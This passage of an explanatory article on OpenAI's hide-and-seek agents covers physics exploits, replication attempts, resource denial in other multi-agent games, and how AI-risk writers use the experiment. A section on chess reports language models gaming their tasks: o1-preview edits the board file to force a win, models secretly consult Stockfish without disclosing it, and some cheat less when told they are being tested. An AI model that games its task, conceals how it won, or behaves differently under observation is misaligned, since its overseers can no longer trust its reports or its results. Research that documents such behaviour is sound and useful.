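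Neither method led to the purposeful building seen in hide-and-seek. OpenAI reports that the agents moved objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion". How the agents used the boxes also depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a new state. When the count covered only the boxes' positions on the floor, agents had to move boxes to earn any reward. When it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, agents interacted with the objects in less meaningful ways, because there were many easier ways to reach a new state.

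A novelty reward is also poorly suited to producing locking, because an agent that locks a box gives up the reward it could have earned by moving the box somewhere new. A hider rewarded for staying hidden, however, gains by leaving the box in a position that keeps the seekers out.

The comparison is good evidence that opponents gave direction to the hiders' use of objects. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion OpenAI was inclined to draw, that competition is the best way to teach agents to use tools. The judgement that one group behaved more sensibly came largely from watching the agents, and people more easily understand agents that are playing a game they know. Agents that are alone also have nobody to deny a ramp to, so the experiment can't show whether adding curiosity to the game would help or hinder denial.

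### Attempts to repeat the result

Neither repetition of ramp denial is fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on the original study, *SRL* and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. Outsiders have had a harder time reproducing the work. In May 2024, a user of the code that OpenAI released for the game asked there whether anyone could reproduce the training.

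Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, tried to replicate the experiment with much smaller batches and agents that could fly. They left out the ramps, because flying agents could go over walls without them, and instead gave the hiders rooms with doors and windows to block. The hiders learned to run away and to build forts. Without ramps, the experiment could not test whether the hiders would go on to learn ramp locking.

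Hiders received a small reward for each moment out of sight, as in the original, but also a reward for closing a door or window. They trained on four levels of increasing difficulty. When Kamal and colleagues trained hiders without these levels for the same 3.3 million steps, the hiders learned only to run away. OpenAI's results with small batches would lead us to expect this, though 3.3 million steps is also very little practice.

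Kamal and colleagues' hiders built forts after 2.3 million steps, while OpenAI's took 25 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. Kamal and colleagues treat the 25 million as steps, so they report that their method is about ten times faster when the true ratio is far larger. The ratio is also less meaningful than they suggest, because their hiders were rewarded directly for part of the behaviour that OpenAI's had to discover.

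In *AgentGarten*, pretrained agents assign credit by writing reviews of their own games. In one game a seeker's leap from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. An agent that can diagnose its failures this way can connect a ramp with a breached fort without needing a critic trained on millions of games. It may not need to wait for the threshold either, since a hider that knows what ramps are for could remove them before ever losing to one. No hider did so in the recorded run. A longer run could show whether such hiders start removing ramps only after losing to them, as OpenAI's did, or in advance, as they should under the max-min argument.

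## How did the agents exploit faults in the simulated physics?

OpenAI built locking into the game, but the agents also learned moves that nobody had put there, some of which depended on errors in how the simulator handled movement and contact. Seekers rode on boxes and launched themselves off ramps, while hiders ran out of the arena behind boxes and forced ramps out through the walls. Removing a ramp this way is also a form of resource denial, since it keeps the ramp from the seekers more thoroughly than locking it does.

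### Riding a box

A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because her feet push it backward as hard as her hands pull it forward. To move it, she would have to push against something else, such as the floor.

OpenAI's agents had no feet. Baker and colleagues modelled them as spheres, and an agent moved by choosing a force that the program applied directly to its body, with no matching push on anything else. This is a reasonable shortcut on the floor, where a walker really could push off the ground. But the program applied the same force to an agent standing on a box. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so an agent that grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself forward takes the box along. If the agent has mass m and the box has mass M, both accelerate at

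a = (F − D) / (m + M)

where F is the agent's push and D is the friction between the box and the floor. In a faithful simulation, the agent's push would come with an equal push backward on the box, and neither would move.

Box surfing became the fifth of the six stages, and OpenAI left it in the game. The hiders responded by locking every box, but this worked only some of the time. Baker and colleagues note that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking them all.

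### Running away with a box

In an early version of the game, agents could leave the play area. The technology site Packt Hub reports that hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues add that the hiders used the boxes as shields. By keeping a box between itself and the seekers, a hider could stay out of sight without building anything, and it could keep running because the plane had no boundary.

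Hiders could run away because the play area had no boundary, which is not an error in the physics. The designers fixed this by giving a reward of −10 to any agent that went outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, as rewards usually do, a hidden hider outside the square nets −9 per step, while one in full view inside it loses only 1. In that case, running away is not worthwhile even for a hider that is certain to be seen.

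### Ramps through walls, and seekers over them

Two other exploits involved collisions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, hiders permanently removed ramps by pushing them through walls at a certain angle. Packt Hub reports that seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps, so two solid objects can overlap at the end of a step. The simulator then applies a force to push them apart. If an agent keeps driving a ramp into a wall at an angle where this force is too weak or points the wrong way, the ramp can come out on the far side. If the force is too strong, it can throw whatever is touching the ramp into the air. These errors probably explain both cases, although a ramp can also lift a fast runner without any error. Someone running at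 3 metres a second who turned all that motion upward would rise about 46 centimetres. A seeker that rose much higher would have needed extra energy, from either its own continued pushing or the simulator's correction.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a better-documented case, in which researchers bred soft robots in simulation by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. Each time, the simulator corrected this by pushing the cells out, which gave the robots free energy that they used to vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed the fault by setting a minimum body size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground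 and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

OpenAI's published fix for ejected ramps was another penalty, under which both teams in the corner-room arena lost reward for taking an object outside. Hiders could not lock ramps there, so without the penalty, ejecting a ramp would have been their only way to remove it permanently. This kind of penalty does not prevent launching, because a launched seeker lands inside the arena.

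### Older cases of the same problem

Researchers knew about physics exploits long before hide-and-seek. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, with over 50 researchers contributing to the final collection. It shows how varied such exploits are, but not how common they are, since it includes only the best stories.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that learned to swim at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used the Euler method, which calculates each new position and speed as if nothing changed during the jump. For a weight swinging on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every jump by

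1 + ω²Δt²

where ω is the rate of swing in radians per second and Δt is the length of the jump. With jumps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once every six seconds gains about 1 percent more energy each second. One that swings 16 times a second doubles its energy at every jump. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the error likewise rewarded fast motion. When he bred creatures for jumping, they found that touching two of their own corners together in a certain way threw them into the air.

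One anecdote comes from a 1997 student contest at the University of Texas, where programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved player began to win by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal, and the fault was in the opponents' programs.

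Fixing one fault in a simulation may only expose another. Physicists working with William Punch wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm produced one with every atom at the same point. After they changed their model to rule this out, the algorithm produced an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Locked ramps and ejected ramps

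Locking a ramp stops the seekers from moving it, but they can still climb it where it stands, which is how they came to surf. Ejecting a ramp removes it permanently for both teams. Since the boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, hiders that reliably ejected both ramps would have made surfing impossible, and the sequence of strategies might then have ended at the fourth stage.

Agents do not need to lock a ramp to eject it or, in the corner-room arena, to drag it indoors. But ejection depends on an error in one simulator, so it is weaker evidence of what agents would do elsewhere.

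### Is box surfing a fault or a discovery?

Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six strategies the agents learned, but they also list it among the behaviours that exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which they hoped future research would remove. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing was exciting to see.

Surfing broke no rule of the game, since agents were free to climb on boxes and grab them. The seekers discovered that they could reach a sealed fort by combining a locked ramp, a loose box and an odd way of moving. But the designers didn't intend agents to push themselves along in mid-air, so surfing is a physics exploit in the sense used here. Quanta Magazine reported that the team saw these unexpected behaviours as proof that its system could find new tasks in a setting with real-world rules. Surfing supports the claim that the system could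 find new tasks, though it didn't follow real-world rules.

With correct physics, a seeker could still have climbed a locked ramp and stepped onto a box, but it would have been stuck there unless a teammate on the floor dragged the box. The hiders would have had less reason to lock boxes they weren't using, so surf defence arose largely because of a mistake in the simulator.

### A chess game with an editable board

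Language-model agents can exploit their environments without any training in them. In early 2025, Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the files that ran the game. Some models used another copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, and some overwrote the game's files.

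The researchers also gave the models a space to write out their reasoning. In one game it was losing, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that the task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". According to an account that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog, it then edited the file that stored the pieces' positions to give itself a dominant position, and forced the engine to resign.

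The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model. López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning 6 percent of its games this way. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

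The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to the word "cheating" because, in his view, the models had solved the task with the moves available to them, including rewriting the board. Palisade had not told them to play only legal chess. But the rules of chess are well known, and o1-preview's notes included a distinction between winning and winning fairly, so the ambiguous instructions can't fully explain the behavior. The study is evidence about exploits rather than resource denial, because consulting an engine acquires a resource and editing the board changes the game itself.

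Hide-and-seek agents found their exploits by trial and error over millions of games, whereas o1-preview could already edit files in its first game. Training for reward may still make such behaviour more likely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers didn't want. The trained models did so between 32 and 170 percent more often than their predecessors. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which featured heavily in the models' training. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

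### What newer models do

Models in 2026 still take such shortcuts, but how often they do so depends heavily on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test devised by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could reach a service running the Stockfish chess engine on the machine where it was playing. The instructions described a test of "your ability to play chess" and gave credit only for a win. Astra used the engine in every game, won 19 of 20 and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then changed the wording without forbidding the engine.

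| What the instructions said they were testing | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| "Your own ability", defined in a linked file as "Your own knowledge" | 3 of 10 |
| "Your own ability", defined in a linked file as "Own reasoning" | 0 of 10 |

Hoang concludes that Astra may have thought "your ability" included its tools, rather than knowingly broken a rule. The results support this, because a model determined to win at any cost would not have accepted nine losses in ten games just because the wording changed. But Hoang had to try 41 versions to find the wordings that worked. Brendan Long replied to the post that someone using an AI for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

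The surrounding software and settings also seem to matter. In echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot from September 2026, Astra did the same chess task in different software at a medium reasoning setting and used the engine in only 3 of 10 games. With a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity added, it used the engine in none and lost all ten. That difference could easily be luck, because even if the appeal had no effect, all three games with engine use would fall in the group without it about one time in ten.

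Other tests suggest that the behaviour is widespread. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five had cheated. In October, Lane (2026) described in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* how Astra tried to use a bot written by a human.

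The newest models seem to cheat less. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on a benchmark built to tempt models, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same statement cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A low rate on an obvious test may therefore understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat when nothing suggests it is being tested.

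## Do agents in other competitive games shut opponents out?

Agents in several other games have learned to shut opponents out, usually by stopping the opponent rather than locking up its tools. But agents trained in much the same way have left each other alone when a resource was plentiful, and in one case they ignored a resource that was hard to fence in. OpenAI's own variants of hide-and-seek are the closest comparison because they kept the boxes and changed what the hiders had to protect.

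### Forts around food

Baker and colleagues tested whether hiders would change where they built if they had a reason to. They placed five food pellets close together in the middle of the arena and gave the hiders extra reward for eating. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, when the food was near and visible and every hider was out of the seekers' sight. Going for food in the open was therefore useless, because one exposed hider stopped the whole team from eating.

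The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena and build their fort around the food. Play went through the same four stages as in the main game, from running and chasing to ramp defence. The amount the hiders ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose once the hiders could build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to stop them. Locking the ramps was the only case of denial, because the seekers earned nothing from food and walling it in only secured it for the hiders.

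A harder version had a single pellet, which vanished when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. A small fort was no longer enough, because the next pellet might appear outside it. Three hiders had eight long boxes that they could use to enclose the whole square, and whether they learned to do so depended on the square's size.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | What the hiders learned to build | Samples of play needed |
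|---|---|---|
| One sixth | A fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| One fifth | A fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| One quarter | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | – |

Going from a fifth to a quarter lengthens the perimeter by only 25 percent, but the hiders stopped competing for the food altogether. The reward for eating was the same in all three versions. The hiders may have built the larger fort by accident too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it. Or they may not have been able to build it with eight boxes in the time available, in which case ignoring the food was the right choice. Baker and colleagues didn't distinguish between these explanations.

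### Trapping the seekers

In the food protection game, Baker and colleagues removed the reward for hiding and scattered 50 pellets over a central square that covered about 44 percent of a walled arena. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker +3 and every hider −3. Collected pellets did not reappear, so each seeker would earn 150 if the team collected them all.

Each episode had three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes, and lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 steps, both teams for the next 40, and only the seekers for the last 60, so the hiders needed a defence that would hold while they could not move. The researchers expected them to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

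That never happened. After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders learned to find the seekers, who couldn't yet move, push them into a corner of the arena and wall them in. Two hiders pushed while the third followed some way behind. As soon as the seekers were in the corner, the third hider grabbed a box and began the trap, placing the box so that the other two hiders could still get out. The hiders used two long boxes to keep the seekers from escaping. Baker and colleagues called the behaviour "completely surprising to us".

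In hindsight, trapping was the better plan because the food was spread over nearly half the floor, while both seekers could fit into one corner. The arena's walls already closed off two sides of that corner, so the hiders could trap the seekers with two boxes and protect all 50 pellets.

This is incapacitation rather than resource denial. The hiders didn't move, lock or cover any of the food pellets, which lay in the open. Instead, they left the seekers unable to walk to the pellets or do anything else that affected the score.

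Baker and colleagues also added a penalty of −1 for hiders that came too close to the outer wall, to keep them near the food. They then varied when the penalty applied.

| When hiders paid for being near the wall | Samples of play before trapping appeared | How the trapping differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the trap closed |
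| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The penalty made trapping slower to learn but didn't prevent it. When the penalty covered the whole episode, the hiders found a way to put the seekers against the wall without going there themselves, and the seekers still ended up in the corner.

The rules helped the hiders a lot, though. Seekers that can't move for 100 steps can't dodge, so they couldn't learn to counter being pushed and could only try to break out afterwards. The seekers in ordinary hide-and-seek also start each game unable to move, but trapping is not among the six strategies that agents learned there, probably in part because a fort around the hiders was easier to discover and already worked well. Hiders could trap seekers in both games, but trapping became the standard strategy only in the one where hiding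 earned nothing.

### Apples and a beam

Hiders gained from anything that hurt the seekers, but in most competition over resources, a rival's loss is not automatically a gain. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied a game of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and pick apples, each worth +1. A picked apple grows back after a fixed number of time steps. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits drops out of the game for a while. The removal itself doesn't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

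Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back, which controlled how scarce they were, and how many time steps a tagged agent stayed out of the game, which they called the conflict-cost. Only the tagged agent bears this cost, so a higher conflict-cost makes a successful shot worth more to the agent that fired it.

They measured aggression by counting how often agents used the beam and dividing by the time both agents were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were slow to return and where tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose. When apples were plentiful, the agents fired less, and DeepMind (2017) wrote in its own summary that they "learn to peacefully coexist".

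### When removing a rival pays

A simple calculation shows why scarcity has this effect. Suppose g apples grow back per step and one agent can pick at most c per step. Two agents that leave each other alone get the smaller of c and g/2 each. Call this the shared rate, s. An agent on its own gets the smaller of c and g, which we can call a. If chasing and tagging a rival takes k steps, during which the agent picks nothing, and the rival then stays out for N steps, the agent's gain is

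N(a − s) − ks

The first term is the extra fruit it picks while alone, and the second is the fruit it gave up to take aim. With invented values of c = 0.5 and k = 10, the result depends on both of the settings that Leibo and colleagues varied:

| Apples growing back per step | Shared rate | Rate alone | Gain if the rival is out for 25 steps | Gain if the rival is out for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
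| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +4 |

In the top row, there are more apples than two agents can pick, so removing the rival doesn't help the remaining agent pick more. Tagging therefore wastes time, however long the rival stays out. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why agents in their richest settings had no motive to fire. In the bottom row, one agent can pick everything that grows. The formula then reduces to (N − k)g/2, so tagging is worthwhile whenever the rival stays out for longer than it took to tag it.

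The middle row shows how wasteful such a move can be. With a 50-step removal, the tagger ends up with 25 apples over the 60 steps instead of 24, while its rival gets 5 instead of 24, so the pair picks 18 fewer apples in total. In the bottom row nothing is wasted, because the tagger gains exactly the four apples that its rival loses. Scarcity thus brings the game close to zero-sum, and the argument for taking options away from an opponent starts to apply.

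The calculation leaves out the risk that the rival fires first. To study this, Leibo and colleagues took policies trained in harsh settings, which fired often, and policies trained in mild ones, which rarely did, and matched them against each other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, even though two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones. Greed was part of the motive, since an aggressive agent could take all the apples from a peaceful one. Aggression also gave an agent some protection against an aggressive rival. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

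Agents also fired more when they gave more weight to later rewards, which makes sense because the apples arrive some time after the shot. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

Agents with larger networks also fired more in Gathering. In the researchers' second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Agents with larger networks hunted together more often. This suggests that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack, rather than making them more inclined to shut others out.

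### Exclusion and a shared stock

Apples in Gathering grow back on schedule however greedily agents pick them. Fish and pasture don't, since a population that people harvest too heavily recovers slowly or not at all. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built this into a larger game with twelve agents, each learning separately. The chance that an apple reappears at an empty spot depends on how many others are growing within two squares of it:

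| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1 percent | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5 percent | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10 percent | 10 steps |

An agent that picks every apple in a patch gets nothing more from it for the rest of the episode, about 1,000 steps, while one that leaves a few apples can keep picking. An agent alone on a small map learned to do almost exactly the latter. With rivals around, leaving apples is much less attractive because another agent may take them.

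Agents could again fire a beam to tag another agent, which removed it for 25 steps without any direct reward or penalty. The group went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful and tagging brought no benefit, so the agents learned to stop doing it. They also kept getting better at finding apples, and eventually picked them so fast that the stock collapsed about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point in training, they gathered less than half as much as at the start, when they moved at random.

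Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, once agents had learned to tag others that were competing for the last apples. They gradually began to do this when apples were more plentiful too. Firing became common, yet the total harvest rose until it slightly exceeded its original level, and the apples lasted for the whole episode.

The stock recovered because removed agents don't pick apples. If each of the twelve spent a fifth of its time out of the game, the field would have to support fewer than ten agents on average. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, so that no agent could be removed, the agents kept exhausting the apples before the game ended. Removing one another therefore left the agents with more apples.

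This may also explain why agents came to tag rivals even when apples weren't scarce. In Gathering, a rival takes only apples that exist now, but in the commons game a rival also reduces the number that will grow later, so agents have a reason to remove it even when plenty are left.

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would go further and hold a territory by letting only one of the twelve agents fire. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out of it. It generally kept its patch healthy and collected more apples than the others, which overpicked the much larger area left to them. An agent that controls a patch has good reason to leave some apples growing, because no other agent will take them. This strategy combines use with denial, since the agent ate the apples it kept from the others.

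Because the agent in that experiment had a weapon that the others lacked, Perolat and colleagues also ran experiments in which every agent had the beam and the walls varied. They measured equality with a score that is 1 when all twelve agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 when one agent collects everything. Scores were lower on maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, which one agent can guard, than on maps with extra entrances or no inner walls.

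On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn how to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. If the regions were equally rich, the others eventually caught up, so some of the inequality came from a head start in learning. But if one region had denser, faster-growing apples, the others never caught up with an agent that learned first and held that region.

A moderate amount of exclusion protected the apples, and the average agent collected the most when five of the twelve agents tagged and seven did not. But after 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with a policy that tagged than with one that didn't, whatever the others did. If every agent follows this incentive, all twelve tag, and the average agent collects less.

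### When the score already pays for denial

Agents in larger games shut opponents out in more elaborate ways, but their designers have often rewarded the behaviour directly. In the team game Dota 2, for example, players earn gold by landing the killing blow on weak enemy soldiers, and a player can "deny" the enemy this gold by killing a soldier on their own side first. The system that beat the professionals learned from self-play, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a reward of 0.15 for every deny.

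The reward also encouraged denying in a second, less visible way. To make the game zero-sum, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each player's reward. A killing blow was worth about 0.4 in total to the player who landed it, so preventing one lowered the enemy average by about 0.08 and raised the reward of each of the five players on the other team by the same amount, even before the bonus for denying.

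OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded the system only for winning or losing. The system learned much more slowly but still consistently beat a hand-written program. It was weak early in the game and coordinated its fights better towards the end. Denying soldiers is mostly an early-game skill, so this weakness tentatively suggests that outcome reward had not taught denying well, though the researchers didn't report how often the system did it.

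Capture the flag is harder to classify. In the version used in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), a team scores by carrying the enemy flag home, but only if its own flag is there. Stealing a flag therefore brings a team closer to scoring and stops the other team from scoring, much as taking a key point does in backgammon. Some agents learned to wait inside the enemy base for the flag to reappear so they could take it again at once. Others learned to defend their own base.

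A comparison agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The successful agents were also rewarded for events during play, such as tagging an opponent, and an evolutionary process adjusted the size of these rewards by copying the agents that won most. Over training, the reward for tagging and the penalty for letting the enemy score both doubled in weight relative to other events. Base defence became more common as that penalty grew. Selection for winning therefore set how strongly agents were rewarded for hindering opponents, but people had chosen which events could earn reward, so this case is only weak evidence that winning alone teaches denial.

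### Blocking that nobody rewarded

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence, from simulated bodies trained to compete in four short contests. In three of them, at least one side is assigned the task of stopping its opponent. In sumo, for example, an agent wins by knocking the other over or out of the ring. But in the fourth, Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to be first to reach a goal behind the other. The winner gets a reward of +1,000 and the loser gets −1,000. If neither reaches its goal, both get −1,000.

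Bansal and colleagues' four-legged agents, called ants, learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs. The researchers did not directly reward either behaviour. They gave agents extra reward for roughly the first tenth of training, but this was for skills such as moving forward and staying upright. Because a draw scores no better than a loss, blocking an opponent helps an agent only if it then reaches its own goal before time runs out.

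Two-legged agents in the same contest mostly avoided each other and ran, though they occasionally collided and tried to recover. The rules and the reward for winning were the same, so their bodies probably explain the difference in behavior. An ant is stable on four legs and can shove an opponent at little risk, whereas a two-legged agent that starts a collision may well be the one that falls. In terms of the earlier calculation, two-legged agents ran a greater risk by shoving and had no more to gain.

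Blocking has since appeared outside simulation. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two small drones to race each other through gates and then flew the trained policies on real hardware. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It received small penalties for crashing and for violent turns. On a six-gate track, a drone that led for the whole lap would earn 110 points, and the one behind it would earn 30.

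The leading drone earns the same 110 points whether its rival is just behind or has crashed, so the race isn't zero-sum and blocking the rival is useful only for staying ahead. In one real race, the leader took a wide line into a gate and left its rival so little room that the rival hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as a learned blocking manoeuvre and note that the drone flew a safer line when its opponent had already crashed.

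A single collision is weak evidence of a strategy, and the same experiments show how easily drones can knock each other out by accident. One policy, trained with a different reward, flew poorly on the real hardware and lost to every other opponent. But its erratic flying made the main policy crash in all three of their races, twice when the main policy was clearly ahead. The comparison with a crashed opponent is stronger evidence, because it shows that the main policy's flying depended on whether it had a rival to beat. In simulation, its top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second once the rival was out of the race, and its speed through the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4.

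## Did the agents learn to seek control, or only moves that win this game?

No one appears to have published a hide-and-seek version of the crashed-drone comparison, in which hiders would encounter ramps that no seeker could use. Without that comparison, hiders learning to lock ramps can be interpreted in three ways.

The hiders were rewarded only for staying hidden, yet they learned to control objects as a means to that end. This may be a small existence proof that such instrumental behaviour can arise without being directly rewarded. A more sceptical reading credits the designers, who supplied a lock, a head start and an opponent, and so left the hiders few ways to win except by denying resources to the seekers. A third possibility is that the policies contain only habits tied to this arena's ramps and boxes, which would not lead the agents to control resources anywhere else.

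These readings are compatible. A reward for hiding could teach agents to deny resources in an arena where denial helps them win, and the learned behavior could still be a habit. But writers on AI risk usually cite the experiment as an existence proof, and what they can infer from it depends on how much of the behavior the arena and the agents' habits explain.

### What writers on AI risk infer from it

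Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the most careful use of the experiment. It defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a flawed objective will by default have reason to seek it. Hide-and-seek is his example of "rudimentary AI systems 'discovering' the usefulness of e.g. resource acquisition". He counts the boxes and ramps as resources because what the agents did with them could greatly affect the reward. He infers that a sufficiently sophisticated planner would likewise try to control money, computing power or infrastructure if doing so would help it.

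Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the hiders, and he doesn't infer that they were seeking power. He adds that the trainers weren't discouraging resource-seeking and seem to have designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps and took them because the seekers could use them, and he thinks the same dynamic could matter between humans and AIs. Ramp locking would not meet his definition of misaligned power-seeking, since the designers expected it and nothing was wrong with the reward.

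Shorter citations tend to omit these caveats. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents the hiders' shelters as evidence that AIs have already developed instrumental goals, and adds that tool use made the agents more powerful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the experiment under power-seeking, as a case of "keep your options open" behaviour.

Option-keeping describes hide-and-seek badly. A hider that shuts itself in a fort for the rest of the game has fewer moves left, and locking a ramp takes options away from the seekers without adding any for the hiders. The mathematical results that people usually cite for option-keeping are about an agent's own options. The max-min argument explains the locking better, and it applies only when an opponent's loss is the agent's gain.

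*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the same experiment to illustrate a different point, that the agents "repeatedly found new and unexpected ways to exploit bugs" in a physics simulator.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the power-seeking argument often combines: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

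The hide-and-seek experiment supports the inference that agents will seek control when it is useful to them, but only for agents whose reward gives them no reason not to. Locking a ramp took the hiders some time but conflicted with nothing else in their reward, so training made it common once it helped. The experiment provides no evidence about agents whose training also penalises taking control, and it has no bearing on the claim about disempowering humanity.

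A broader survey, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), found the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the experimental evidence weak, with demonstrations only in toy environments. It also notes that researchers can observe what an agent does but not what goal, if any, it has learned, a difficulty that applies to the hiders too. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher interviewed for the project, said of agents that seem to have learned the wrong goal, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

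### How much the arena supplied

Baker and colleagues give the sceptical reading some support. They describe the range of strategies in their arena as "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would go beyond the six they observed. The arena has two ramps and at most nine boxes, so agents have few strategies to try.

Hiders in the corner-room arena kept the ramp from seekers without locking it, so the lock matters less than it seems to. *AutoDIME* (2022), a paper on automatically designing training environments, describes the same result in a slightly modified version of that arena. The hiders' head start may matter more. Every variant that Baker and colleagues describe includes it, so their results can't show whether hiders would learn to deny seekers the ramps if both teams could move from the start.

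Agents find useful moves by chance, and *AutoDIME* notes that this is less likely in a larger arena. When the designers chose the size of the arena and the number of objects, they also partly chose which strategies the agents were likely to find.

When the hiders had to protect scattered food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort, but the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner instead. It is therefore too strong to claim that the designers left the hiders no alternative to resource denial. But the trapping also weakens the case that the hiders learned a general lesson about resources, because their winning move didn't involve the food.

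### What the agents could do elsewhere

If the hiders had learned something general about controlling objects, it should help them in other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new single-agent tasks. They compared agents whose starting parameters came from hide-and-seek or curiosity training, or were random.

| Task | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
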